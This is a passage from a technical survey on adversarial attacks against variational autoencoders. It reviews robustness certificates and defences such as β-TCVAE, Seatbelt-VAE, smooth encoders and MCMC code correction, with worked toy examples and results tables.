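The classifier was 100% accurate on clean signals. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic also put the discrete code inside the classifier, with no decoder, and this version was about 90% accurate under PGD attack.

They call the attacks white-box, meaning that the attacker knows the model. But their formulas use only the classifier's gradient, so in the two-stage setup the attacker knows nothing about the filter. In *PurSAMERE*'s terms, this is a grey-box attack. The VAE's 54% and the VQ-VAE's 95% are therefore upper limits on how well the filters would do against an attack on filter and classifier together. *A look at adversarial attacks on radio waveforms from discrete latent space* (2025), an earlier study from the same project,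 also measured how many code entries an attack changed, which would be a useful starting point for such a joint attack.

Results for other filters suggest that knowing the filter could help an attacker a lot. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested simple filters for AI agents that process pages as images. When the attacker learned which filter was in use, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 8.3% for JPEG compression and from 39.6% to 12.1% for random noise. *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of compression as a filter, criticises earlier work for testing an improved defence only against the attack that had broken the previous version. Neither paper's figures are for VAEs.

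An ordinary VAE may not be the best autoencoder for defending a classifier. *A Generative Model based Adversarial Security of Deep Learning and Linear Classifier* (2020) placed several types of autoencoder in front of digit classifiers and found that the VAE performed worst. It attributes this to VAEs being generative models meant for other uses. A simpler explanation is that the latent code had only two dimensions, which left little room for the details that distinguish digits.

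### Using the VAE as the classifier

Schott and colleagues give two reasons why filters based on generative models have failed. Many adversarial images look like normal data, so the filter leaves them unchanged, and the classifier behind the filter is as vulnerable as before. They therefore removed the separate classifier, trained one VAE for each of the ten digits, and gave each new image the label of the VAE that fit it best.

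They also dropped the encoder at test time. For each class y, the model searches for the code that gives the highest value of

$$\ell_y^*(x) = \max_z \Big(\log p_y(x|z) - \mathrm{KL}\big[\mathcal{N}(z,\sigma I)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big]\Big)$$

by trying 8,000 random codes and improving the best one with 50 gradient steps. The formula is close to the ELBO, but with a single code that the search finds directly. An attacker can no longer exploit an oversensitive encoder. In the toy, the best code for (2, 0.2) is 2 if one ignores the KL term, where the encoder gives 3.

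The model classified 99.0% of clean digits correctly. The median distance to a misclassified image was 2.3, against 1.1 for the plain classifier, and many of the altered images looked to a person like something between two digits. This version was much weaker against attacks that limit the change to each pixel. With changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, its accuracy fell to 8%, and only a variant that first turned every pixel fully black or white did well, at 77%. The search for codes makes gradients hard to compute, which might have weakened some attacks, so Schott and colleagues added attacks that need no gradients and one designed for their model. In a preliminary test on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the model reached only 54% accuracy before any attack.

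Ghosh, Losalka and Black (2018), in *Resisting Adversarial Attacks using Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*, kept the encoder but used the decoder to check it. Their prior has a separate cluster of codes for each class, and an input gets the label of the nearest cluster. The model rejects the input if its code is too far from that cluster's centre or if the reconstruction error is too high. To make the model label a 2 as a 6, an attacker has to move the code into the cluster for 6. The decoder then draws a 6, which differs from the altered 2, so the reconstruction error is high and the model rejects the input.

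On clean MNIST digits, the model labelled 97.97% correctly, got 0.22% wrong and rejected 1.81%. FGSM attacks on the encoder alone produced at most 3.89% wrong labels. Ghosh and colleagues then attacked the encoder, the decoder and both rejection limits together, using 100 images from each class of MNIST and SVHN and every possible wrong class as the target. The model always either gave the right label or rejected the input. This is stronger evidence than a grey-box test, but it comes from one attack, designed by the same people as the defence.

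The defence also depends on sharp reconstructions. When Ghosh and colleagues let the encoder set its own standard deviations, as an ordinary VAE does, the reconstructions became blurrier. They then had to loosen the limit on reconstruction error, and the model rejected far fewer attacks. They warn that the method may not scale to varied photographs, since it can only be as good as the VAE's images.

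### Attacks that use a VAE as a tool

Some attacks use a VAE without trying to fool it. In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) use the VAE from the image generator Stable Diffusion to build adversarial examples for classifiers. They encode an image, then change the code by gradient descent until the decoded image misleads a classifier. The VAE's weights stay fixed, and it works normally. The decoder mostly produces smooth, large-scale changes, which the researchers expect to mislead many classifiers besides the one used in the search.

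They tested 1,000 photographs on nine classifiers. The average success rate was between 89.9% and 98.4%, depending on which of the nine was used for the search. Encoding and decoding the images without any attack misled the classifiers in only 10.2% of cases, so most of the success comes from the search. The changes are often noticeable, however. Eight participants judged only 19.0% of the altered images to be originals, compared with 91.5% of the unaltered ones.

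*Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) also searches a VAE's codes for adversarial inputs, but with tabular data. The VAE's own reconstruction errors can change a classifier's answer before the attack begins. Training the VAE with an added classification loss reduced the accuracy lost to these errors by 43 to 82% on six datasets.

Attacks of this kind are a particular problem for VAE filters. Every image that the Latent Transfer Attack produces is an output of the decoder, so some code reproduces it exactly, and a filter built on the same decoder might return it almost unchanged. In the toy example, an attacker could use the input (2.6, 0), which the filter returns exactly. Shaar and colleagues tested a filter based on a diffusion model, but not a VAE filter. When they ran the search on one common classifier, 63.9% of their attacks still succeeded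 despite the filter, compared with 35.5% for the best of the other attacks.

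## What makes an autoencoder easy to disturb, and can a limit be guaranteed?

The results for DRAW showed that a failed attack proves little about a VAE's robustness. A guarantee has to cover every perturbation up to a given size. Several groups have proved such guarantees for VAEs, and their formulas also show which properties make a VAE easy to disturb.

### From the input to the output

A perturbation reaches the output in two steps. The encoder turns the change in the input into a change in the code, and the decoder turns the change in the code into a change in the output. For a small perturbation δ,

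$$g(\mu(x+\delta)) - g(\mu(x)) \approx J_g J\,\delta$$

where J is the encoder Jacobian and J_g is the same kind of matrix for the decoder. In the toy autoencoder, the encoder stretches a perturbation by up to √26, or about 5.1, and the decoder leaves its length unchanged.

How much the encoder stretches a perturbation can be misleading on its own. Without random sampling, an encoder could return codes ten times smaller and the decoder could multiply them by ten, and the outputs would be the same. But if the codes are sampled and the posterior's standard deviation stays the same while they shrink tenfold, the noise in the output becomes ten times larger. It therefore makes sense to measure how far a perturbation moves the code in units of that standard deviation.

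### r-robustness and the margin

Camuto and colleagues built their definition around this noise. A VAE is r-robust to a perturbation δ of the input x if

$$P\big(\lVert g(z_a) - g(\mu(x))\rVert \le r\big) > \tfrac12$$

where z_a is a code drawn for the altered input and g(μ(x)) is the clean reconstruction, decoded from the posterior mean. The output then stays within r of the clean reconstruction more often than not. The margin R(x) is the largest size for which this holds for every shorter perturbation. A larger margin means a more robust VAE, and the user chooses r.

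Suppose the toy autoencoder draws its codes with a standard deviation of 0.5, and r = 1. Without an attack, the output for (2, 0) stays within 1 of (2, 0) when the noise is less than two standard deviations, which happens 95.4% of the time. An attack that moves the mean code by 1 puts the mean output at the edge of the allowed range, so about half of the draws fall outside it. Moving the code by 1 takes a perturbation of size 1/√26, so the margin is about 0.196.

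The noise also sets a minimum for r. With a standard deviation of 0.5, half of the toy's unattacked outputs lie more than 0.34 from the clean reconstruction, so for a smaller r the VAE fails the test before any attack. Camuto and colleagues derive a formula for the smallest r, which gives 0.71 in the toy. They call it a necessary condition, but their proof only shows that a larger r is sufficient. At r = 0.5, the toy still passes the test without an attack, because 68% of its outputs lie within that distance of the clean reconstruction.

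The margin of a trained VAE can be estimated by running the maximum damage attack with a limit on the perturbation's length and lowering the limit until the outputs stay within r more than half the time. This estimate may be too high, since it depends on how good the attack is.

### A formula for the margin

Their main theorem gives a lower bound that needs no attack:

$$R(x) \;\ge\; \frac{\min_j \sigma_j(x)\;\Phi^{-1}\big(P_0\big)}{\lVert J\rVert_F}$$

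Here P₀ is the probability that the unperturbed input's output stays within r of the clean reconstruction. The function Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. It gives 0 for a probability of 0.5 and 1.69 for 0.954. The denominator is the Frobenius norm of the encoder Jacobian, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the toy,

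$$R \ge \frac{0.5 \times 1.69}{\sqrt{26}} \approx 0.166$$

which is about 15% below the true margin of 0.196.

The gap arises because the formula includes the decoder only through P₀, which doesn't specify which codes decode badly. The proof therefore assumes the arrangement that helps the attacker most, in which a flat boundary separates the good codes from the bad ones and faces the direction where the posterior is narrowest. With the toy's decoder, the bad codes lie on both sides of the mean, each side starting two standard deviations away and holding 2.3% of the draws. The worst-case decoder puts the whole 4.6% on one side, where the boundary is only 1.69 standard deviations away, so the attacker has to move the code by 0.845 instead of 1.

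In a real VAE, two more features of the formula can make the bound too low. The formula uses the smallest standard deviation of any code dimension, so a single precise dimension can lower the bound even if an attacker can hardly change that dimension. It also uses the Frobenius norm, which combines the stretch in every direction, although a perturbation has only one direction. If an encoder stretched 20 directions equally, the norm would be √20, or about 4.5, times the largest stretch, and the bound would be too low by the same factor.

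The bound could also be too high because the proof replaces the encoder with its linear approximation at x, which is exact for the toy example but not for neural networks in general. Camuto and colleagues point out that networks with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero, are linear in pieces. For these, the approximation is exact as long as the perturbation stays within the piece that contains x. Beyond that piece, the approximation has an error of unknown size. The bound is therefore a good estimate of the margin, but it is a strict guarantee only when someone has checked that the encoder is linear over the whole range.

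In a test with five trained networks and 25 inputs, the bound was fairly tight and had a nearly linear relationship with margins estimated by attack. Inputs with larger margins also lost less likelihood under attack. The networks were small, with fully connected layers of 400 units and codes of 20 numbers for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, or 64 for CIFAR-10.

### Why the theorem ignores the standard deviation's response

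The theorem assumes that a perturbation changes the posterior mean but not the standard deviation. Camuto and colleagues justify this with their earlier finding that attacks do most of their damage by changing the mean.

But that experiment allowed perturbations far larger than those the approximation covers, so it doesn't show whether the mean also dominates close to the original image. Fixing the standard deviation at the same value for every input avoids the question, and they note that this usually reduces performance only slightly.

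### A margin fixed before training

The theorem can only assess a trained VAE, one input at a time. Barrett and colleagues wanted a margin that holds for every input and that the designer can choose in advance, so they used Lipschitz constants. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. It limits the stretch everywhere, while the Jacobian describes it only near one input, so no linear approximation is needed.

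Suppose the decoder has Lipschitz constant a, the encoder's mean has Lipschitz constant b, and the standard deviations σ are the same for every input. Let α be the probability with which the output must stay within r. Camuto and colleagues fix α at one half. The shift is the distance between two random outputs, as in Barrett and colleagues' version of the attack.

The proof starts from the distance between the two codes. A perturbation of size ‖δ‖ moves the mean by at most b‖δ‖, and the random draws add some distance of their own, so

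$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_a - z\rVert^2 \le b^2\lVert\delta\rVert^2 + 4\lVert\sigma\rVert^2$$

The decoder multiplies distances by at most a, so the output can only move by more than r if the codes are more than r/a apart. Markov's inequality states that a positive quantity exceeds a threshold with a probability of at most its average divided by that threshold. Applying it to the squared distance gives

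$$P(\text{shift} > r) \le \frac{b^2\lVert\delta\rVert^2 + 4\lVert\sigma\rVert^2}{(r/a)^2}$$

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most 1 − α and solving for ‖δ‖ gives the global margin:

$$R \ge \frac{1}{b}\sqrt{(1-\alpha)\left(\frac{r}{a}\right)^2 - 4\lVert\sigma\rVert^2}$$

In the toy example, a = 1, b = √26 and r = 1. With α = 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the expression under the root is 0.5 − 1, which is negative, so there is no certificate. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the expression is 0.46 and the certified margin is 0.133.

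The certificate is missing at a standard deviation of 0.5 because the proof is loose. By this definition, the VAE's true margin there is about 0.195. Markov's inequality gives a crude bound because it uses only the average. The factor of 4 is also larger than necessary, since two independent draws with the same standard deviation contribute 2‖σ‖². Using that value would raise the certificate at a standard deviation of 0.1 slightly, to 0.136. For codes with at least two dimensions, Barrett and colleagues also derive a second bound from the tail of the chi-squared distribution, and the certified margin is the larger of the two.

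A designer then has to build networks that respect the limits. Barrett and colleagues keep each layer's weight matrix orthonormal, so that it never lengthens a vector. They replace ReLU with GroupSort, an activation that sorts values in small groups and so preserves gradients better. They then multiply each layer's output by a fixed factor to set the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. For a three-layer network with a Lipschitz constant of 5, that factor is the cube root of 5, or about 1.71.

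### How much the certificates rule out

Barrett and colleagues tested constants of 5, 7, 10 and 12 on MNIST, with r = 8, α = 0.5 and codes of 10 numbers. The next table shows what their formulas give for those settings when ‖σ‖ = 0.1. The last column is the change to each pixel, in steps of a 255-step grey scale, when the certified perturbation is spread evenly over all 784 pixels.

| Lipschitz constant of encoder and decoder | Certified margin | Change per pixel, in steps of grey |
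|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 0.11 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 0.04 | 0.3 |

These margins are much smaller than the perturbations of length 1 to 10 that researchers have used in attacks. The limit on the output is also loose, since a shift of 8 is about 0.29 per pixel and a typical MNIST digit is only about 9 away from an entirely black picture. Even for the strictest of the four models, the guarantee is therefore only that an almost invisible change will probably not wipe out the digit.

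With a stricter threshold of α = 0.95, the chi-squared bound is the larger one. For a constant of 5, it certifies 0.15, while the formula above gives only 0.06.

In every test, the margin estimated by attacking the VAE was larger than the certified one. Lipschitz-constrained VAEs also had larger estimated margins on average than a standard VAE, and smaller Lipschitz constants gave larger margins. In one example, an attacker tries to make a 7 reconstruct as a 2. For perturbations of the same size, the attack was less successful on a VAE with Lipschitz constants of 5 than on a standard one, but it became more successful on both as the perturbations grew. Barrett and colleagues accept that their bounds are often loose, and argue that this may be unavoidable for a guarantee made before training.

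### Does a wider posterior help?

Camuto and colleagues conclude that a larger encoder variance makes a VAE more robust, but the certificate of Barrett and colleagues shrinks as the variance grows. The toy model helps separate two effects because its encoder and decoder stay fixed while the standard deviation changes. The table uses r = 1 and a probability of one half. The true margin measures the shift from the noiseless reconstruction.

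| Standard deviation | Bound from Camuto and colleagues | True margin | Certificate from Barrett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.195 | 0.196 | 0.133 |
| 0.5 | 0.166 | 0.196 | none |
| 1 | 0.093 | 0.183 | none |
| 1.5 | none | none | none |

In the toy example, more noise never increases the margin, even when the margin is computed with the formula that multiplies by the standard deviation. The term Φ⁻¹(P₀) is the number of standard deviations between the mean and the bad codes. Halving the standard deviation roughly doubles this number, so the product stays close to the actual distance. Camuto and colleagues warn that too much noise will eventually make the reconstructions unreliable, but they expect the multiplier to dominate while the noise is small, which doesn't happen in the toy example.

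They trained separate MNIST models, adding 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1 to the standard deviation, and found that the estimated margin grew as they added more. This is probably because the extra noise changed the network during training. A decoder that trains on noisier codes has to return similar outputs for codes that lie further apart, so it should become flatter. Barrett and colleagues capped the stretch of both networks directly, and in their models the standard deviation hardly affected the estimated margins. Both findings fit the idea that noise helps by shaping the network during training, but nobody seems to have tested this directly, for instance by changing the noise of a trained VAE without retraining it.

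If the explanation is right, a designer could train with noise and remove it at test time. Barrett and colleagues note that their bound depends only on the standard deviation at test time. Without noise, a perturbation δ changes the output of a Lipschitz-constrained VAE by at most ab‖δ‖, so in the toy example the output would change by at most 1 for every perturbation of norm up to 0.196.

Some researchers weight the KL term more heavily as a defence, but this widens the posterior and shrinks the encoder Jacobian at the same time, so it doesn't separate the two effects either.

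### What the guarantee costs

The margin of any VAE that reconstructs well can't be much larger than r, because moving one training image towards another must move the output by about the same distance. In the toy example, an encoder that ignored x₂ would reach this limit, with a true margin of about 1, and would reconstruct the training data just as well as before. But if the encoder and decoder together shrank distances to 0.8 of their length, the margin would rise only to about 1.25, and the model would reconstruct the input (2, 0) as (1.6, 0).

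In real VAEs, the trade-off appears much earlier. Barrett and colleagues found that Lipschitz constants were useful only between about 5 and 10. Below 5, reconstruction suffered too much, and above 10, the models were no more robust than standard VAEs. Even if both networks have a constant of 5, the output can move up to 25 times as far as the input. Reconstruction quality, measured as average log-likelihood on MNIST test images, fell steadily as the estimated robustness margin rose, but the paper doesn't report how much visible detail was lost.

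The Lipschitz constraint also made the VAEs spread their codes much more widely than the prior, so a code drawn from the prior often fell where the decoder had seen little training data. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a network that can't stretch distances has to place its codes further apart to keep inputs distinguishable. Raising the weight of the KL term reduced the spread.

Camuto and colleagues first tried to reduce the computation needed by penalising the encoder Jacobian during training. This made the VAE worse at generating images, so they varied the standard deviation instead.

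### Guarantees from intervals

Another approach, interval bound propagation, follows a whole range of inputs through the network at once. Each pixel starts as an interval, and each layer's arithmetic gives intervals that are guaranteed to contain the true values. For example, if each coordinate of the toy input (2, 0) may change by up to 0.1, the code and the first coordinate of the output must both lie between 1.4 and 2.6.

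Intervals are exact here but can be too wide in deeper networks, because they don't account for how values depend on each other. Suppose an encoder first computed u = x₁ + 5x₂ and v = x₁ − 5x₂ and then averaged them, which gives x₁. The true range is 1.9 to 2.1. The intervals for u and v are both 1.4 to 2.6, so the interval for their average is also 1.4 to 2.6, six times as wide as the true range.

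Condessa and Kolter (2020), in *Provably robust deep generative models*, used intervals to compute a lower bound on the ELBO that holds under any allowed perturbation, then trained the VAE to raise that bound. Since the ELBO compares the output with the altered input, their guarantee limits the reconstruction error together with the KL term, whereas the guarantees of Camuto and Barrett and their colleagues limit the output shift. Condessa and Kolter's models had a higher likelihood under strong attacks but a lower one on unaltered inputs, the same trade-off as in robust classifiers.

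*Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (Xu, Banerjee et al., 2025) combines intervals with a probability threshold and does not constrain the Lipschitz constants or the standard deviation. The method first finds a box of codes that contains at least a chosen share of the draws from every posterior that an allowed perturbation can produce. It then uses intervals to bound the decoder's largest error over that box. Because the decoder is deterministic, this turns a problem about infinitely many probability distributions into an ordinary one about a single network.

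In the toy example, when the standard deviation is 0.5 and each coordinate changes by up to 0.1, the mean code lies between 1.4 and 2.6. A box that holds 95% of the draws for every such mean must extend 1.645 standard deviations beyond this range on each side, from 0.58 to 3.42, so the output stays within 1.42 of (2, 0) at least 95% of the time. If the threshold is one half instead of 95%, the distance is about 0.61. The Lipschitz formula gives no certificate for r = 1 at this standard deviation.

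Training lowers the error over the box, so the encoder learns to produce compact posteriors and the decoder learns to change little across them. Xu and colleagues tested the method on images and on wireless communication, where VAEs estimate how a radio channel distorts a signal. They report much better worst-case errors than earlier methods, with only slightly worse performance on ordinary inputs.

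### Discrete codes and larger networks

For an autoencoder with discrete codes, a guarantee can state how large a perturbation may be before the output changes at all. *Lipschitz-Driven Noise Robustness in VQ-AE for High-Frequency Texture Repair* (2024) gives the tolerated perturbation as

$$\frac{d_C - 2\gamma}{2L}$$

where L is the encoder's Lipschitz constant. The rest of the formula follows if d_C is the smallest distance between two entries in the code list and γ is the distance from the encoder's output to its nearest entry. If the toy rounded its codes to whole numbers, the input (2, 0) would tolerate 0.5/√26, or about 0.098, without any change in the output. Just beyond that, the output would jump by 1. The paper checked its prediction with blur and random noise on a short video of a talking face, which is a much easier test than an attack.

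Proofs for larger networks are difficult because finding the exact worst case is NP-hard, meaning no known method does it efficiently in general. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020) uses a more precise relaxation than intervals on the decoder of an MNIST VAE with about 10,000 internal activations. On 100 images, the share it certified nearly matched the share that survived an attack, for changes to the code of up to a tenth of a standard deviation. With interval bounds, a gap between the two shares appeared at much smaller changes. But the VAE's own random sampling usually moves the code by far more than a tenth of a standard deviation.

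*Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020) takes the codes of two images that share some attributes and bounds how much of the straight line between them decodes to images with the same attributes. This tests the decoder's smoothness, not its response to an altered input.

Barrett and colleagues trained all their models on a 2017 laptop with 8 GB of memory. No published guarantee appears to cover autoencoders as large as those in current image generators. Layer-by-layer methods become harder to use as networks get deeper, because the intervals widen at each layer and the Lipschitz constants multiply. If each of a network's 30 layers stretches distances by at most a factor of 1.2, the guaranteed limit for the whole network is 1.2³⁰, or about 237, although it may never stretch any real image by nearly that much.

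## Which defences have been tried, and how well do they hold?

Limits on Lipschitz constants come with a proof of robustness. Most other defences do not, so the evidence for them is that attacks have failed, which is weak evidence if the attacker did not take the defence into account. If a defence changes the VAE's weights during training, an attacker who has the new weights automatically attacks the defended model. But if it adds a step at test time, the attacker may not know about the step or may leave it out when searching for adversarial inputs.

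### Heavier penalties on the code

The simplest defence is the β-VAE, which weights the KL term more heavily. Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019) explain why this might help in *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*. If a VAE added almost no noise to its codes, nothing in training would make neighbouring codes decode to similar images. The decoder could then act like a lookup table, where a tiny shift in the code gives a completely different image. Wider posteriors discourage this because training on noisier codes should flatten the decoder, as the previous section explained.

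The β-VAE pays for wider posteriors with much worse reconstructions. Willetts and colleagues therefore put the extra weight on only one part of the KL term, the total correlation, which measures how strongly the code dimensions depend on each other across the dataset. If q(z) is the average of the posteriors of all training images, the objective is

$$\mathrm{ELBO} - (\beta-1)\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big)$$

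The penalty is zero when the dimensions are independent, 0.14 for two Gaussian dimensions with a correlation of 0.5, and 0.83 when the correlation is 0.9. A VAE trained with this penalty is called a β-TCVAE. On CelebA with β = 10, its posteriors were wider than those of the β-VAE. The link to robustness is indirect, however. The penalty was invented to produce codes that separate the features of an image more cleanly, but the gains in robustness generally did not come from such codes.

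The Seatbelt-VAE, its designers' stronger model, has a stack of codes and penalises the total correlation of the top one. In their first attempt, the decoder received only the bottom code, and the penalty did not bring the robustness seen in single-code models. The designers suspect this was because an attacker only had to control that code. In the Seatbelt-VAE the decoder receives all the codes, so the attacker has to match all of them.

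In one example, the attacker tries to make each model reconstruct a photograph of Hugh Jackman as Anna Wintour. The plain VAE returns a face that looks substantially like Wintour's. The β-TCVAE returns a face that is neither Wintour's nor a good likeness of Jackman, and the Seatbelt-VAE still returns Jackman.

Willetts and colleagues attacked each model 500 times with each of three losses, one on the output and two on the codes. With the KL loss on the codes, the attacker's final loss was about 10 million times higher for the most heavily penalised Seatbelt-VAEs than for those with β = 1, but the negative log-likelihood of the target image, given the attacked code, only doubled.

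The factor of 10 million is hard to interpret, because an attacker always has two simple options. Leaving the input unchanged gives a loss equal to the divergence between the posteriors of the original and the target. Replacing the input with the target leaves only the penalty on the perturbation, which is almost nothing at the smallest penalty weight, about one millionth. A working search should never end with a loss above the lower of these two. A high loss at a small weight therefore means that the search failed, while a high loss at a large weight may only mean that the model places the two clean images far apart. Willetts and colleagues also report that the search against the Seatbelt-VAE never moved far from the original input, which suggests that it got stuck.

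The test on classifiers is easier to interpret. A classifier was trained on the codes, then each image's code was moved towards that of an image with a different label. The table gives the classifier's accuracy before and after.

| Model | SVHN, clean | SVHN, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 72% | 15% | 57% | 16% |
| β-TCVAE | 69% | 46% | 49% | 26% |
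| Seatbelt-VAE | 78% | 57% | 48% | 39% |

The Seatbelt-VAE lost the least accuracy under attack on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, part of its smaller drop comes from its lower starting accuracy, which was 9 points below the plain VAE's. These attacks used a single penalty weight and targeted the latent codes, not the classifier.

### Re-tests of the penalties

Kuzina and colleagues found that β-VAEs trained on Fashion-MNIST fit test images less well as the weight on the KL term increased. The average negative log-likelihood, where lower is better, was 233.9 at β = 1, 235.5 at β = 2, 239.0 at β = 4 and 250.6 at β = 10. The rise of 16.7 from β = 1 to β = 10 means that the model gives a typical test image about 18 million times less probability. Targeted and untargeted attacks still succeeded at β = 10, even though they moved the codes less.

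A second paper by the same researchers, *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC* (Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak, 2022), compared both penalties with a plain VAE. The researchers trained models with β at 2, 5 and 10 and kept the most robust. They then searched for the change of at most 0.1 per pixel that moved the posterior furthest. The table gives the MS-SSIM similarity between the clean and attacked reconstructions, and higher values mean a more robust model. Colour MNIST consists of digits in seven colours.

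| Model | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Colour MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| β-VAE | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.35 |

The β-VAE helped on two datasets and hurt on the third. The β-TCVAE did not help on any of the three at this limit, though it helped on MNIST when the limit was 0.2. The β-VAE's figure for Colour MNIST comes from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 0.75, which is probably a copying error because it is also the MNIST figure.

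The same experiments support Willetts and colleagues' claim that raising β worsens reconstruction. On MNIST, raising β from 1 to 10 multiplied the squared reconstruction error by 4.3 in the β-VAE and by 2.9 in the β-TCVAE. The re-test covered only β-TCVAEs with a single code, so it does not contradict the results for the Seatbelt-VAE.

The toy autoencoder shows why these penalties may fail. Both are computed only on training images, where x₂ is always 0, so the weight of 5 on x₂ never affects the KL term. Suppose a heavier KL term halved the weight on x₁ to pull the codes towards 0, and the decoder doubled each code to compensate. The model would reconstruct the training images exactly as before, but a perturbation of 0.2 in x₂ would now move the output by 2 instead of 1. Real data varies in more directions, but a penalty on training images can only control the encoder in the directions in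 which those images vary.

Another option is to make the latent code deterministic instead of random. Saseendran, Skubch and colleagues propose a deterministic autoencoder trained to resist attacks, and report better robustness and image generation. Removing the randomness is unlikely to be enough by itself, since Tabacof and colleagues found ordinary autoencoders, which are also deterministic, slightly easier to attack than VAEs.

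### Training the encoder on nearby inputs

Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Representations with Smooth Encoders*, identify the same gap in the ELBO. They trained a tiny VAE with a limited set of possible inputs and codes. The encoder could place a single peak of probability anywhere among the codes for each input, and the decoder could do the same among the inputs for each code. The decoder became smooth, but the encoder did not, because it kept its initial values for inputs missing from the training sample.

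Their remedy gives the encoder something to learn away from the data. For each training image x, a PGD search finds the altered image x′, within a fixed limit per pixel, whose posterior is furthest from that of x. Training then pulls the two posteriors together. The distance is a version of the Wasserstein distance, which for Gaussians with independent dimensions has the square

$$W^2 = \lVert \mu(x)-\mu(x')\rVert^2 + \lVert \sigma(x)-\sigma(x')\rVert^2$$

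The altered image affects only the encoder. The decoder still learns from the original images alone, so the model does not start to generate altered ones.

In the toy example, a perturbation of size 0.2 can move the code by up to 0.2√(1 + w²), where w is the weight on x₂. Reconstruction of the training data doesn't depend on w, so even a weak penalty would reduce w to 0 if the weight on x₁ stayed at 1, and the largest possible shift would fall from 1.02 to 0.2.

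*Task-Agnostic Robust Representation Learning* (2022) describes a similar method that uses the KL divergence between the two posteriors instead of the Wasserstein distance. It gives the ordinary KL term only a small weight, because a larger weight may limit what the code can express.

The PGD search makes training slower. *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder* (Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues, 2020) presents a later method that avoids the search. When a VAE decodes a code and encodes the result, the new code often differs from the old one, and after several rounds the image drifts. The method adds a term that keeps the two codes close, using images that the decoder makes during training. A variant applies this to a VAE that has already been trained and needs no training data.

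Cemgil and colleagues compared the methods on Colour MNIST. They froze each encoder, trained a linear classifier on its codes to recognise the digits, and attacked encoder and classifier together. The table gives the classifier's accuracy, and the training time as a multiple of the plain VAE's.

| Encoder | No attack | Limit 0.1 per pixel | Limit 0.2 per pixel | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
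| Plain VAE | 93.8% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 1 |
| Smooth encoder, trained at 0.1 | 94.3% | 89.6% | 1.8% | 4 |
| Smooth encoder, trained at 0.2 | 95.7% | 92.6% | 87.3% | 4 |
| Autoencoding VAE | 97.3% | 88.1% | 54.8% | 1.5 |
| Finished VAE, trained further on its own images | 94.1% | 72.8% | 20.8% | 1.5 |

The smooth encoder trained for attacks of size 0.1 was nearly useless against attacks of size 0.2, so its designer has to guess the attack size in advance. The autoencoding VAE degraded more gradually as attacks grew.

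Its success is a little surprising, because a consistent encoder can still be sensitive. The toy's decoder only produces points on the first axis, and the encoder maps (z, 0) back to exactly z, so the toy is perfectly consistent despite its weight of 5. The consistency term would penalise that weight only if the decoded image included random noise off the axis, as a draw from a Gaussian decoder does.

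On CelebA, accuracy depended heavily on the feature being classified. With a limit of 0.1 per pixel, the autoencoding VAE kept 85.2% accuracy on baldness and 68.9% on eyeglasses, but only 3.6% on smiling. The baldness figure is less impressive than it looks because bald faces are rare, so a classifier that always answered "no" would score very well.

In these tests the attacker had the weights of both networks, but the only attack was PGD, and the score measures changed labels rather than damaged reconstructions. A perturbation could move a code far along a direction that the linear classifier doesn't use, which would damage the reconstruction without changing the label.

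Published results also disagree on how well a plain VAE reconstructs images. Cemgil and colleagues report a squared error of 1,369 and an FID of 12.4 for theirs on Colour MNIST. Kuzina and colleagues got 261 and 2.1. They suspected a mistake in the earlier papers and contacted the researchers, though they note that the implementations and test procedures may differ. If the larger errors are right, the robustness figures come from VAEs that reconstructed poorly to begin with.

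### Correcting the code at test time

The correction that Kuzina and colleagues propose leaves the trained VAE as it is. They assume that an attack succeeds by pushing the code to a place where the encoder is wrong and the decoder could tell. The decoder implies its own distribution over codes for an input, called the true posterior:

$$p(z|x) \propto p(x|z)\,p(z)$$

A code has high posterior probability if it is plausible under the prior and decodes to something close to the input. The encoder only approximates this posterior distribution. An altered input still looks almost like the original, so codes that reproduce it well should also reproduce the original well, even if the encoder chose a very different code.

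The toy input (2, 0.2) shows the effect. The encoder gives it the code 3. With a Gaussian decoder whose noise level is 0.1, the log of the score is

$$-\frac{(2-z)^2 + 0.2^2}{2 \times 0.1^2} - \frac{z^2}{2} + \text{constant}$$

The 0.2² term is the same for every code, so the attacker's change to x₂ does not affect the true posterior. That posterior is a Gaussian with mean 1.98 and standard deviation 0.1, and a code drawn from it decodes to a point near (1.98, 0). Schott and colleagues relied on the same property when they replaced the encoder with a direct search for the best code.

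For a real decoder nobody can write the true posterior down, but one can draw from it with a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, which takes a long series of random steps that visits each code in proportion to its score. Kuzina and colleagues use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which works as follows:

1. Encode the altered input and take the resulting code as the starting point.
2. Give the code a random push, then let it move for up to 20 small steps, with the gradient of the score steering it towards better codes.
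3. Accept the new position with a probability that depends on how well the steps preserved the sum of two terms, one for the score and one for the push. Otherwise return to the old position.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 between 500 and 2,000 times, and decode the last code.

They also bound the distance between the corrected codes and the encoder's codes for the original image. The bound has three parts. The first shrinks as the chain runs longer, the second is the encoder's own error on the original image, and the third vanishes as the perturbation shrinks. The theorem explains why the method can work, but it guarantees nothing for an actual attack because it gives no figure for the third part at any particular perturbation size.

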